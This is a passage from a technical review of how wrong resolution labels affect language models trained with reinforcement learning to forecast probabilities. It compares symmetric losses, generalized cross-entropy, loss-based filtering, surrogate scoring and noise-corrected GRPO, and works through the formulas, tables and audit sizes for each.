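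The distinction helps reconcile the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues altered their answer keys at random, which probably marked as correct many answers that the model seldom gave. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily produce them again. Gupta and Joshi similarly attribute the disagreement to the difference between random errors and wrong labels that follow the model's own errors.

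That explanation doesn't account for every result. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also used active labels, replacing correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong one. Most models did about as well with up to 30% wrong labels as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, while Llama models began to deteriorate at 50%.

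Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. This may have made the model more resistant to wrong labels, because it could already find the correct answer to every problem. A small Llama model improved with 70% wrong labels only after further training on mathematical text, and it improved most when the team had also trained it on worked reasoning.

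*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* proposes replacing a problem's recorded label with the model's most common answer if that answer stays the same and becomes steadily more frequent during training. With half the labels wrong and active, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. The method works because skills learned on correctly labeled problems lead the model to the right answer on mislabeled ones.

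A forecaster cannot repair its labels by replacing each recorded answer with its own most common forecast. It can't work out by reasoning alone whether an event with a 10% chance happened, so the replacement would remove genuine upsets from the data along with resolver errors.

### Why a wrong yes-or-no label always has an effect

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong label, and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gives it some probability, so the label is active whenever the sampled forecasts differ. The size of its effect is easy to calculate. Take two sampled forecasts, *a* and *b*, where *b* is higher. Under the Brier score, a recorded yes gives *b* a reward that is higher by

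(*b* − *a*)(2 − *a* − *b*),

while a recorded no gives *a* a reward that is higher by

(*b* − *a*)(*a* + *b*).

For forecasts of 0.04 and 0.06, these differences are 0.038 and 0.002, so one false yes cancels 19 correct noes. If the event never happens and the resolver records a false yes 5% of the time, the two pressures balance when the forecasts are around 0.05, the *r* that the theory predicts.

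In mathematics, a wrong label gradually stops affecting a model as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, because fewer of its samples match the wrong key. The reverse happens in forecasting. A false yes pushes harder against a forecast the more confident the model is that the event won't happen, so wrong labels have the most influence on the forecasts that were closest to correct.

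Open-ended questions, such as who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine, restore part of the protection against wrong labels. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) train models to give one answer and a probability *q* that it is right. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² plus a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, and −*q*² for an incorrect one. If the recorded name is wrong and no sampled answer contains it, training cannot reinforce that name. But the reward still depends on *q*, and is −0.09 at *q* = 0.3 and −0.81 at *q* = 0.9, so training makes the model less confident even in a correct answer.

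### Leaked answers and doubtful ones

Chandak and colleagues also provide the closest evidence from forecasting. To build their data set, OpenForesight, they used a language model to write about 745,000 questions with answers from about 248,000 news articles. A different model rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article did not clearly support the answer. It then chose the best question from each article and rewrote passages that gave the answer away. After further filters, 52,183 questions remained.

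To see what the filtering achieved, the team trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data with identical settings.

| Training questions | Result |
|---|---|
| 30,000 without filtering | Forecasts became worse |
| 30,000 after removal of leaked answers | Forecasts improved |
| 10,000 after all filtering | Higher accuracy and better scores than with the 30,000 |

Chandak and colleagues report that a model trained on questions filtered only for leakage needed about three times as much data and computation to match one trained on fully filtered questions.

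The damage in the top row is mostly evidence about leakage rather than wrong resolutions. A leaked question reveals its own answer, and the recorded answer can still be correct. If the background to a question about Ukraine's next prime minister names the winner, the model can earn its reward by copying the name. It learns to look for the answer in the text, which is useless for a real forecast. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their answer before the editing stage, so the model had many chances to learn this shortcut.

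The difference between the other two rows is better evidence about wrong resolutions, because the full filter rejected questions with poorly supported answers. But the 10,000 questions all came from *Forbes*, and the full process also removed numerical answers. It is also unclear whether the 30,000 questions had already passed the check on their answers before the editing stage. The comparison shows that filtering as a whole helped a great deal, but not how much of the benefit came from removing wrong answers.

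The final set may also contain wrong answers. A larger model, given the source article, agreed with 95% of the recorded answers. The other 5% could be that model's mistakes or errors in the data, and even the answers it agreed with could be wrong if the article was wrong.

Chandak and colleagues also say that yes-or-no questions make rewards noisy, because a model that reasons poorly can still be right half the time by luck. This happens even when the labels are correct.

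### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained forecasters on resolutions flipped at controlled rates. The Polymarket and OpenForesight projects used recorded answers of unknown quality, and the mathematics studies controlled the errors but did not reward probabilities. An experiment that rewarded probabilities and controlled the errors could measure how far a model's forecasts move from *p* toward *r*.

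An experiment on mislabelled resolutions would need several thousand questions with outcomes that are hard to dispute, such as match results and official statistics, checked against two independent sources. The researchers would flip some of the labels before training and keep them flipped, so that every forecast in a group faced the same error. Useful error rates would be 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, with separate runs for errors in both directions, false yeses only and false noes only. Another run would put the same number of errors on one recognizable kind of question. A control run would delete the affected questions instead of flipping their labels, to separate the harm of a wrong label from the loss of a correct one.

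Each version would need several training runs, because chance differences between runs could easily exceed the effect of a few wrong labels. The test questions would keep their correct outcomes.

Even then, average scores would be a weak measure at realistic error rates. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 5% of labels are wrong in each direction. A model that moves all the way from the true probability *p* to the probability of a "yes" label *r* worsens its Brier score by only 0.0008 when scored against what actually happened. That difference would be twice its standard error with about 1,900 test questions, even with no variation between training runs.

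Comparing the forecasts directly would be more sensitive. The researchers could plot the forecasts of a model trained on flipped labels against those of a model trained on correct labels for each question. If both models learned what the theory predicts, the points would lie along a line with slope 1 − *e0* − *e1* and intercept *e0*. With 5% errors in each direction, the slope would be 0.9 and the intercept 0.05. Random differences between training runs also flatten such a line, so the researchers would need to compare it with the line from two models both trained on correct labels.

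## Losses that tolerate wrong labels, and their cost to honest probabilities

Researchers were dealing with wrong labels in image and text classification long before anyone trained language models to forecast. One of their remedies leaves the labels alone and changes the loss, the penalty that training minimizes (a reward with its sign reversed). With a suitable loss, random labelling errors can have almost no effect on a classifier's accuracy, but in forecasting the same loss can do more damage than the errors.

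### Symmetric losses

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss noise-tolerant if the best classifier under noisy labels is as accurate as the best one under clean labels. They prove that a loss has this property under uniform errors if it is symmetric, meaning that the penalties for all possible answers add up to the same constant whatever the forecast. For a yes-or-no question and a forecast *f*, the condition is

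*L*(*f*, yes) + *L*(*f*, no) = *C*.

Absolute error, the distance between forecast and answer, meets this condition. The penalty is 1 − *f* after a yes and *f* after a no, which always add up to 1. The two Brier penalties add up to between 0.5 and 1, depending on the forecast, and the sum of the two log penalties has no upper limit.

Suppose a resolver flips each answer with probability *e*, and *L* is the penalty under the true answer. The average penalty under the recorded answer is

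(1 − *e*)*L* + *e*(*C* − *L*) = *eC* + (1 − 2*e*)*L*.

The first term is the same for every forecast, and the second is the clean penalty multiplied by a constant, so if *e* is below one half, the forecast that minimizes the clean penalty also minimizes the noisy one.

The choice of loss can greatly affect accuracy. When Ghosh and colleagues added 60% label noise to the training data for networks that recognize handwritten digits, accuracy on clean test images fell from 99.4% to 58.9% with the log loss, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with absolute error.

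### The best report under absolute error

If an event has probability *p*, the expected absolute error of a forecast *f* is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*f*.

This is a straight line in *f*, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 0 for every event with a chance below 50% and 1 for every event with a chance above 50%, so an event with a 1% chance gets the same forecast as one with a 40% chance. Symmetric label errors do no harm because they never move *r*, the probability of a recorded yes, across 50%.

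If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that minimized absolute error perfectly would answer 0 on half the questions, and a quarter of those events would happen. Its Brier score would be 0.25, the same as for a constant forecast of 0.5, while reporting the true probability *p* would score 0.167. A model trained on the Brier score with 5% of labels wrong in each direction would report *r*, the probability of a positive label, which would worsen its score by only 0.0008. Switching to absolute error would worsen the score 100 times as much as the label errors would.

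The comparison reverses for events whose outcome is nearly certain. When *p* = 0.01, a forecast of 0 is closer to the true probability than the 0.059 a model learns from the noisy labels. With these error rates, rounding to 0 is more accurate than reporting *r* whenever the true probability is below about 4.5%.

Even the protection for accuracy depends on a condition that forecasting rarely meets. When false yeses and false noes have different rates, the proof by Ghosh and colleagues requires the best classifier to have a clean loss of zero. For absolute error, that means the input must determine the answer, as a clear photograph does but a question about next month doesn't. With the earlier rates of 2% for false yeses and 12% for false noes, an event with a 53% chance has *r* = 47.6%, so the wrong labels switch the best report under absolute error from 1 to 0.

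### Why tolerance conflicts with properness

Olmin and Lindsten prove that no robust loss is strictly proper. They call a loss robust if every model that minimizes it on clean labels also minimizes it on noisy ones. If such a loss were strictly proper, only the clean-label probabilities *p* would minimize it on clean labels, and only the noisy-label probabilities *r* would minimize it on noisy labels. But robustness requires *p* to minimize it on noisy labels too, so *p* would have to equal *r*. The proof assumes that the model can represent either set of probabilities and that label errors change the probabilities on at least some questions.

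The result does not rule out a loss built from the resolver's known error rates, because the formula for such a loss changes with the resolver. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses a loss of this kind to recover the expected log loss under correct labels.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than recovering *p*, but symmetric losses don't guarantee it either. For a yes-or-no question, Olmin and Lindsten show that a symmetric loss has one best report for all events with a true probability above 50% and another for all events below. The loss alone determines both numbers. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, and the events in the two groups occur 80% and 20% of the time, the model is calibrated by luck. If every true probability then moved halfway toward 50%, the best reports would stay the same but the events would occur 65% and 35% of the time. For absolute error, the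 two reports are 1 and 0, so the model is calibrated only if every outcome is certain.

The same limit applies to newer symmetric losses, such as those built from functions of a single variable in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026).

The conflict is easier to see in the size of the training updates. Under the Brier score, as calculated earlier, one recorded yes offsets 19 recorded noes at forecasts around 5%, so forecasts can settle there. Under absolute error, one recorded no offsets one recorded yes, which reduces the influence of false yeses and genuine upsets equally.

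Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, reach a similar conclusion for a broad class of symmetric losses. The best model's output shows only whether *p* is above one half, so they warn against these losses when a task needs a measure of confidence.

Symmetric losses are good for training a model to rank, which means scoring the yes above the no in a pair of examples. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer, wrong labels just shrink this loss and add a constant. The best ranking therefore stays the same, and nobody has to know the error rates. In one test with emails, 65% of the examples labelled positive and 45% of those labelled negative were truly positive. A model trained with a symmetric loss ranked a random positive above a random negative 90.9% of the time, compared with 79.2% for one trained with the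 logistic loss, a form of log loss.

A forecaster could learn to rank events by probability this way, then set the probabilities themselves using an audit set, a sample of questions whose resolutions somebody has rechecked more carefully. But a proper score also preserves the ranking when error rates are fixed, so the advantage of a tolerant loss would be faster learning from limited data. Neither method preserves the ranking when the errors depend on the question.

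Some of the tolerance seen in experiments may come from difficulties in training rather than from the loss itself. Olmin and Lindsten took networks that had already memorized wrong labels and trained them further with absolute error. These networks still overfitted the noise, and they reached a lower training loss than networks started from random weights, which had apparently got stuck before they could memorize anything.

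### Generalized cross-entropy

Absolute error is also hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, used it to train a network on correctly labelled photographs in 100 classes. The network never got above 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, but with the log loss it reached 39.9% in seven. The log loss gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong, which speeds up learning but also magnifies the effect of wrong labels.

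Their compromise, generalized cross-entropy, has the penalty

(1 − *s*^*q*)/*q*,

where *s* is the probability that the forecast gave to the recorded answer. As *q* approaches 0 the penalty becomes the log loss, and at *q* = 1 it becomes absolute error. With 40% label noise on the same photographs, *q* = 0.7 gave 61.8% accuracy, against 48.2% for the log loss and 9.0% for absolute error.

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the forecast that minimises the expected value of this loss. For a yes-or-no question, the odds of that forecast are the odds of *r* raised to the power 1/(1 − *q*). Any *q* between 0 and 1 therefore pushes forecasts away from 50%, while symmetric label errors pull them toward it.

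The table shows the best forecast under several losses when 5% of labels are wrong in each direction. Label smoothing here replaces each yes with 0.95 and each no with 0.05.

| True probability | Log or Brier | Cross-entropy, *q* = 0.17 | Cross-entropy, *q* = 0.7 | Absolute error | Brier with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.103 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.176 |
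| 0.30 | 0.320 | 0.287 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.338 |

The usual setting of 0.7 would badly distort a forecaster's probabilities, turning a 30% chance into 7.5%. But the mild setting of 0.17 comes closer to the true probability than the log or Brier score in every row. Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021) develop this idea formally in *Being Properly Improper*, proving that an extended form of this loss can recover the clean probability from a distorted one.

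No single value of *q* works for a mixed set of questions, because recovering *p* exactly requires a *q* of about 0.11 for an event with a 30% chance, 0.17 for 10% and 0.40 for 1%. The errors also have to be roughly symmetric. If the resolver records 5% of true noes as yes and makes no other mistakes, an event with a 70% chance has *r* = 0.715, and a *q* of 0.17 raises the forecast to 0.75, further from the true 70%. Someone who knows the error rates well enough to avoid this could correct the score directly instead.

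In Bondugula and colleagues' tests on clean images, the effect on calibration varied widely between datasets. After training with 40% label noise, generalized cross-entropy had a calibration error of 8.6% on pictures of clothing, against 33.5% for the log loss. On photographs in 100 classes, generalized cross-entropy did worse, with 37.2% against 6.1%. Exaggeration probably helped with the clothing because most of those pictures leave little doubt about the class, so the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Bondugula and colleagues also propose a version whose rescaled output is a proper forecast, but for a flexible model trained on wrong labels, a proper forecast is again *r*.

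### Label smoothing and bounded scores

Label smoothing mixes each recorded answer with an even split between the options. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes the idea behind it as being "conservative" with noisy labels. With the table's targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the best forecast under the log or Brier score is 0.05 + 0.9*r*. A model would learn the same forecast if a second resolver flipped another 5% of the answers at random. Smoothing therefore moves the target further from *p* when errors are symmetric.

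Label smoothing can help during training by discouraging extreme forecasts before a model memorizes individual labels. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites one study that found it reduced the effect of label noise and another that found it flattened probabilities too much when noise was high. A forecaster that sees each question only once has less to gain because it has little chance to memorize the answers. If a model is overconfident because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards, removing that division addresses the cause.

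Replacing the log score with the Brier score is the safest of these changes because it caps the penalty from any single label without changing the best forecast. The cap helps most in small data sets and in evaluation.

Squared error (the Brier score for several classes) does not reliably protect a model from wrong labels in training. In the digit experiment with 60% noise, it reached 97.7% accuracy, almost as good as absolute error. But when Ghosh and colleagues trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 30% noise, squared error reached only 65.1%, compared with 64.7% for log loss and 73.5% for absolute error. The film reviews are closer to forecasting because they have only two possible labels. Charoenphakdee and colleagues likewise found that a bounded loss from which probabilities can be recovered performed far worse than symmetric losses on heavily corrupted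 labels.

### Discarding the labels with the highest loss

Another common method discards the examples that fit a model's predictions worst, on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong. A gentler version only gives them less weight. Ding, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness*, note that reducing an example's weight as its loss rises is equivalent to using a robust loss. This weighting therefore conflicts with honest probabilities just as robust losses do.

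Among 1,000 correctly labelled questions about events with a 10% chance, about 100 resolve yes and 900 resolve no. A well-calibrated model forecasts 0.10 on each, so every yes has a Brier loss of 0.81 and every no a loss of 0.01. Dropping the 5% of questions with the highest loss removes 50 yeses and leaves 50 among the remaining 950 questions. A model trained on those questions learns a probability of about 5.3%. If a second round drops 5% of what remains, only three yeses are left and the rate falls to 0.3%.

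In a mixed data set, the filter removes upsets from the most confident forecasts first. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model knows them, the 5% of labels with the highest loss are those recording outcomes that happened despite having less than about a 22% chance. A model trained on the remaining labels would learn that events below 22% never happen and that events above 78% always do, even though every original label was correct.

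Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss would go further. In their experiments, it excluded any example whose recorded label had a predicted probability of 50% or less. In yes-or-no forecasting, that would remove every outcome the model had forecast as unlikely.

The method works for images because a surprising image label is usually a mistake. Suppose a model is correctly 99% sure that a photograph shows a cat rather than a dog, and 20% of labels are wrong. A "dog" label is then wrong 96% of the time. If 5% of labels were wrong in each direction on the questions with a 10% chance, the 1,000 records would contain 95 correct "yes" labels and 45 wrong ones, so only 32% of these surprising labels would be mistakes. Zhang and Sabuncu expect their approach to work where a model's predictions can separate correct labels from wrong ones.

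Dropping 50 of those 140 yeses would bring the rate to 9.5%, close to the true 10%. But about 34 of the 50 would be genuine, and the rate is close only because the number dropped nearly equals the number of false yeses. Nothing ensures that a filter applied across many kinds of question will match that number for each kind.

Relabelling has similar problems. Changing the 50 most surprising yeses to no in the correctly labelled set would teach the model to forecast 5%. Mixing each label with the model's current forecast is less harmful but doesn't remove the error. Under the Brier or log score, the forecast still settles at *r*, because the average of the mixed labels equals the forecast only at *r*.

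High loss is more useful as a guide to which labels to check. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that ranking examples by a language model's loss located errors better than earlier methods. They also show why flagged labels need checking before anyone deletes them. When workers rechecked 1,310 film reviews that an earlier method had flagged, they judged 769 of the labels (59%) correct. Random errors had distinctly high losses, but the losses on human errors overlapped with those on correct labels. Unlike a film review, which contains the evidence for its label, a forecasting question leaves the outcome open.

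### Filtering on evidence from after the event

The best argument for filtering is that it doesn't have to depend on how far a label is from the forecast. By the time a model trains on a question, the event is over, and a company filing, an official result or a second news report may show what happened. A checker who looks at that evidence without seeing the forecast can keep a well-documented upset and reject a wrong but unsurprising label, such as the one on the Strategy contract.

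If checking every label would take too long, the forecast can still help decide which to check first. Checking only the 140 recorded yeses in the example would take about 30 hours, at the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured. Correcting the 45 false ones would lower the share of yes from 14% to 9.5%. The five false noes would remain, and estimating how common such errors are would require checking a random sample of the other labels.

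Evidence-based filters can introduce their own bias. Like the lookup programs described earlier, a rule that keeps only well-documented answers may delete too many "no" answers. The standard of proof has to suit both "yes" and "no" answers, and where sources conflict, somebody has to judge how much to trust each source.

Correcting a wrong label is also better than deleting it. Among 1,000 questions about events with a 10% chance, a 12% false-no rate would leave 12 true yeses recorded as no, and a 2% false-yes rate would leave 18 true noes recorded as yes. If a perfect check found all 30 errors, deleting those questions would leave 88 yeses in 970, or 9.1%, while correcting the labels would restore the 10% rate.

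## Correcting scores and rewards for known error rates

Repairing labels one at a time requires evidence about each question. Someone who knows only how often a resolver errs can't tell which labels are wrong, but can change the score so that their effects cancel on average. The forecast with the best expected score is then *p*, the probability of the event, instead of *r*, the probability of a recorded yes.

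### The corrected score

The correction replaces the usual penalty for a forecast *f* with two new ones, *A* when the record is yes and *B* when it is no. They have to average out to the right penalty whether or not the event happened. If *L* is the original penalty, that requires

(1 − *e1*) × *A* + *e1* × *B* = *L*(*f*, yes)

*e0* × *A* + (1 − *e0*) × *B* = *L*(*f*, no),

where *e1* is the false-no rate and *e0* the false-yes rate. Solving the two equations gives

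*A* = [(1 − *e0*)*L*(*f*, yes) − *e1* *L*(*f*, no)] / (1 − *e0* − *e1*)

*B* = [(1 − *e1*)*L*(*f*, no) − *e0* *L*(*f*, yes)] / (1 − *e0* − *e1*).

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) introduced this correction for classifiers trained on labels with two error rates, one for each class. Liu and Chen applied it to forecasts under the name surrogate scoring rules and proved that the expected corrected score equals the expected score under correct labels. The corrected score is therefore strictly proper for the event if the original score is.

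Suppose a model forecasts 0.03 and the resolver has a 2% false-yes rate and a 10% false-no rate. The ordinary Brier loss is 0.9409 after a yes and 0.0009 after a no. The corrected losses are 1.048 and −0.020.

The corrected loss can be negative, unlike a squared error, because it only has to match the squared error on average. When the event doesn't happen, 2% of the records are wrongly marked yes, and each gives the forecaster a loss of 1.048. The other 98% each give a loss of −0.020, which offsets almost all of that and leaves an average of 0.0009, the same as with correct labels.

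Under the Brier score, the correction amounts to replacing the recorded label *z* with (*z* − *e0*)/(1 − *e0* − *e1*). In this example, the corrected label is 1.114 for a recorded yes and −0.023 for a recorded no. The corrected loss is the squared distance between the forecast and this label, plus a term that does not depend on the forecast.

### The cost in variance

The correction removes the bias but makes each score less reliable. The gap between *A* and *B* is the ordinary gap divided by 1 − *e0* − *e1*, so a single record changes the score more. Liu and Chen derive a variance with (1 − *e0* − *e1*)² in its denominator. The table shows how many questions a forecaster would need to estimate an event's frequency from corrected labels, as a multiple of the number needed with correct labels.

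| False-yes and false-no rates | 50% event | 10% event | 1% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 5% and 5% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 20% and 20% | 2.8 | 5.9 | 46 |
| 40% and 40% | 25 | 68 | 607 |

At the error rates measured for automated resolvers, the correction's drawback is modest except for rare events. When the two error rates add up to one, the formula divides by zero. This is consistent with Liu and Chen's result that such records contain no information about the event.

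Natarajan and colleagues prove their result for bounded losses, but the log loss has no upper limit. In the example, the corrected log loss after a recorded no is −0.16 for a forecast of 0.001 and keeps falling as the forecast approaches zero. If a model sees only noes on some kind of question, or memorizes which questions resolved no, it can lower its loss without limit by moving those forecasts closer to zero. The corrected Brier loss doesn't have this problem, because after a recorded no it has a finite minimum at a forecast of 0.

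### Correcting the forecast instead

Another method keeps the penalty unchanged and uses the error model to convert the forecast before scoring it. A forecast of 0.03 becomes 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.03 = 0.0464, which the program scores against the recorded outcome. The average score is best when the converted forecast equals *r*, which happens when the original forecast equals *p*. The loss is never negative, and the log loss after a recorded yes can't exceed about 3.9, because the converted forecast never falls below the false-yes rate.

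*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) calls this forward correction and calls Natarajan and colleagues' method backward correction. Forward correction often did better in the paper's experiments with image classifiers. Both methods are optimal with unlimited data, so the paper suggests that the difference comes from optimization. Backward correction adds up losses whose weights can differ by orders of magnitude, which makes learning harder.

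That advantage mostly disappears with the Brier score, because the two methods then rank any set of forecasts identically on every question. The forward version only shrinks the differences between the forecasts' scores, multiplying them by (1 − *e0* − *e1*)², or 0.77 in the example. The choice matters much more for the log score, where only the forward version is safe.

The simplest option is to train on the uncorrected records and convert the finished model's forecasts afterwards, using

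*p* = (*r* − *e0*)/(1 − *e0* − *e1*).

This takes almost no computation, and the model doesn't need retraining when the error rate estimates improve. But it can give impossible values. With the same error rates, a forecast of 0.01 becomes −0.011 and a forecast of 0.95 becomes 1.057. This happens because a model only estimates *r*, or because the resolver is more reliable on that question than on average. Rounding the corrected values to 0 and 1 makes the forecasts more certain than the data can justify.

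Conversion also assumes that training has fully moved the model's forecasts to *r*. A model may already have a reasonable estimate of *p* from pretraining, and it may not learn the resolver's errors in a short training run. If it correctly forecasts 0.03 for an event with a 3% chance, conversion lowers the forecast to 0.011. Correcting during training avoids this problem because the target is *p* from the start.

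For a yes-or-no decision, moving the threshold is enough. At these error rates, an event with a 50% chance of happening has a 46% chance of being recorded as a yes, so the best rule is to answer yes whenever the model's estimate of *r* is above 0.46.

### Paying forecasters before the answers arrive

Organizers have used surrogate scores to judge human forecasters. In a program run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, participants estimated whether thousands of findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if other researchers repeated the work. The program planned only about 100 repetitions with new data and 150 with existing data, and results would take about a year. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Replication Markets* how they paid monthly prizes without waiting for the results. They constructed a stand-in answer for each finding from the participants'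 forecasts, estimated its error rates, and ranked participants by their surrogate scores.

Participation rose after the prizes began. There is weaker evidence that the prizes went to the best forecasters. Combined forecasts that gave more weight to people with high surrogate scores correlated strongly with prices in the project's prediction market, but the participants in both could share the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues say they cannot claim much about whether they found the real experts.

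In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested five ways of ranking forecasters without using outcomes, including surrogate scoring, on 14 sets of human forecasts whose outcomes were known. They then combined the forecasts of the top 10% on each question, or the top ten people if that was more. The combined forecasts were more consistently accurate than those from four existing methods, but the differences among the five ranking methods were not statistically significant. The gain therefore supports selecting forecasters by comparison with their peers more than it supports surrogate scoring in particular.

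Ranking people is also easier than training a model. Scores used for ranking only have to put better forecasters ahead after many questions, whereas in training every score changes the model.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* applies the correction to reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming. In its noise model, a grader accepts a wrong answer with one fixed probability and rejects a right answer with another, and its errors are independent across answers.

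Training with such a grader settles at a lower success rate because GRPO balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and grading errors weaken only the reward, multiplying it by one minus the sum of the two error rates. By the paper's formula, a model that starts with a 30% success rate and trains under a strong penalty, with a weight of 2, ends at 54% if the grades are correct. It ends at 47% if the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones.

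The lower end point depends on that penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models graders with the same two error rates. Gupta and Joshi note that, in its analysis, a model trained without the penalty eventually reaches the same end point as it would with correct grades, but more slowly.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* corrects a reward by subtracting the rate at which wrong answers are accepted, then dividing by one minus the sum of that rate and the rate at which correct answers are rejected. This has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant and dividing by its standard deviation removes any multiplier. The paper therefore either skips the division by the standard deviation or divides by an estimate of the spread that correct grades would have produced. It estimates this spread from the variance of the corrected rewards, after subtracting the part due to grading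 errors.

With the division dropped, the largest gain was on school mathematics problems, where a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. The three other pairings of a model and a grader gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. In programming, one model improved from 9.0% to 10.5% and the other by 0.1 points.

There are reasons to be cautious about these gains. When the program uses one pair of rates everywhere and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, about 1.7 for the grader behind the largest gain. That strengthens the reward relative to the drift penalty, so reducing the penalty might give much the same benefit. The main experiments also left out GRPO's usual cap on update size, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected model's accuracy by about six points.

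Another comparison suggests how much results can vary between runs. The plain correction should cancel out when the ordinary division is in place, but one model scored 72.8% with the correction and 76.5% without it. By the paper's own argument, the two methods produce the same updates, so this 3.7-point gap, which is larger than most of the gains, must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. The paper instead takes the drop as confirmation that the divisor needs adjusting too.

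### When the reward is a Brier score

Applying that formula directly to a Brier reward would not fix a forecaster, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another rescales the advantages but leaves *r* as the target. The correction has to act on the label, as *A* and *B* do, because that is where forecasting errors occur.

The table applies the corrected Brier score to the earlier group of four forecasts, with a 2% false-yes rate and a 10% false-no rate. It shows each answer's advantage, without the division by the standard deviation.

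| Forecast | Recorded no, ordinary | Recorded no, corrected | Recorded yes, ordinary | Recorded yes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.115 | +0.124 | −0.285 | −0.330 |
| 0.20 | +0.085 | +0.090 | −0.115 | −0.138 |
| 0.30 | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| 0.60 | −0.235 | −0.249 | +0.365 | +0.433 |

A false yes still reverses the order of the whole group, and the correction makes the resulting update stronger. Other questions compensate for this, because correctly recorded noes now favour low forecasts slightly more. For events that don't happen, the average advantage of the 0.10 forecast is 0.98 × 0.124 − 0.02 × 0.330 = 0.115, the same as with correct labels. The correction therefore depends on having many similar questions.

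The correction also requires removing the division by the standard deviation. When the forecasts in a group are close together, their rewards rise almost linearly with the forecast after a recorded yes and fall almost linearly after a recorded no. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both lines equally steep, which erases the correction and leaves only the direction set by the recorded outcome. The forecast for the earlier event with a 53% chance, which the resolver records as yes only 47.6% of the time, would still drift toward zero. The adjusted divisor in *Noise-corrected GRPO* doesn't solve this, because it relies on errors being independent within a group, and here all the answers share one label.

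Leaving out the division seems to do little harm. When Ye and colleagues trained the same forecasting model with and without it, the division made both the Brier and log scores progressively worse, whichever of the two the model was trained on, while the accuracy of the model's top choice stayed about the same.

The reward for answers that contain no valid probability also needs a smaller adjustment. Han and colleagues set it at −1, the lowest possible ordinary Brier reward. Under the corrected score, a forecast of 0.03 earns −1.048 when the recorded outcome is yes, so an answer with no valid probability would earn more than that forecast in the same group. With these error rates, the reward for such an answer would have to be below −1.114 to be lower than that of every valid forecast.

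### How precisely anyone knows the rates

All these corrections need the error rates, which the training records can't supply on their own. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the data available during training generally aren't enough to identify wrong answers that a grader accepted. They base their correction on audits, in which someone checks a sample of the grader's decisions.

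*Noise-corrected GRPO* set aside 1,494 problems for this purpose, 747 with correct answers and 747 with answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Even with this many problems, its 95% guarantee allows the factor that the method divides by to be off by about 18% to 24%. Corrupted answers may also be easier or harder to catch than a model's own mistakes.

Forecasting audits have been much smaller. Bosse and colleagues found four errors in a sample of 100, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Suppose 12% of some group of questions resolve yes, and a true yes and a true no are equally likely to be recorded wrongly. The corrected probability of yes is then 7.9% at the central estimate, 10.7% at the low end of the interval and 2.7% at the high end. If only 5% resolve yes, the high end gives a negative probability.

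The false-yes and false-no rates are even less certain separately. Of the four errors, one was a false yes, one was a false no, and two were missed annulments. If the sample contained about 70 true noes and 30 true yeses, roughly the proportions in the full set, the 95% interval is almost zero to 7.7% for the false-yes rate and almost zero to 17% for the false-no rate.

Zhu and Kang point out that even if a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. On questions with a 1% chance of a yes, a false-yes rate of 3% would produce about three false yeses for every real one. To estimate a false-yes rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, an auditor would need to check about 750 questions whose true answer is no, which would take roughly 160 hours at 13 minutes each.

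Natarajan and colleagues avoided audits by tuning the rates on held-out data. That method doesn't work for probabilities. If the held-out questions have the same faulty resolutions, a model that reports *r* gets the best ordinary score, so tuning would select error rates of zero.

### Guessing too high or too low

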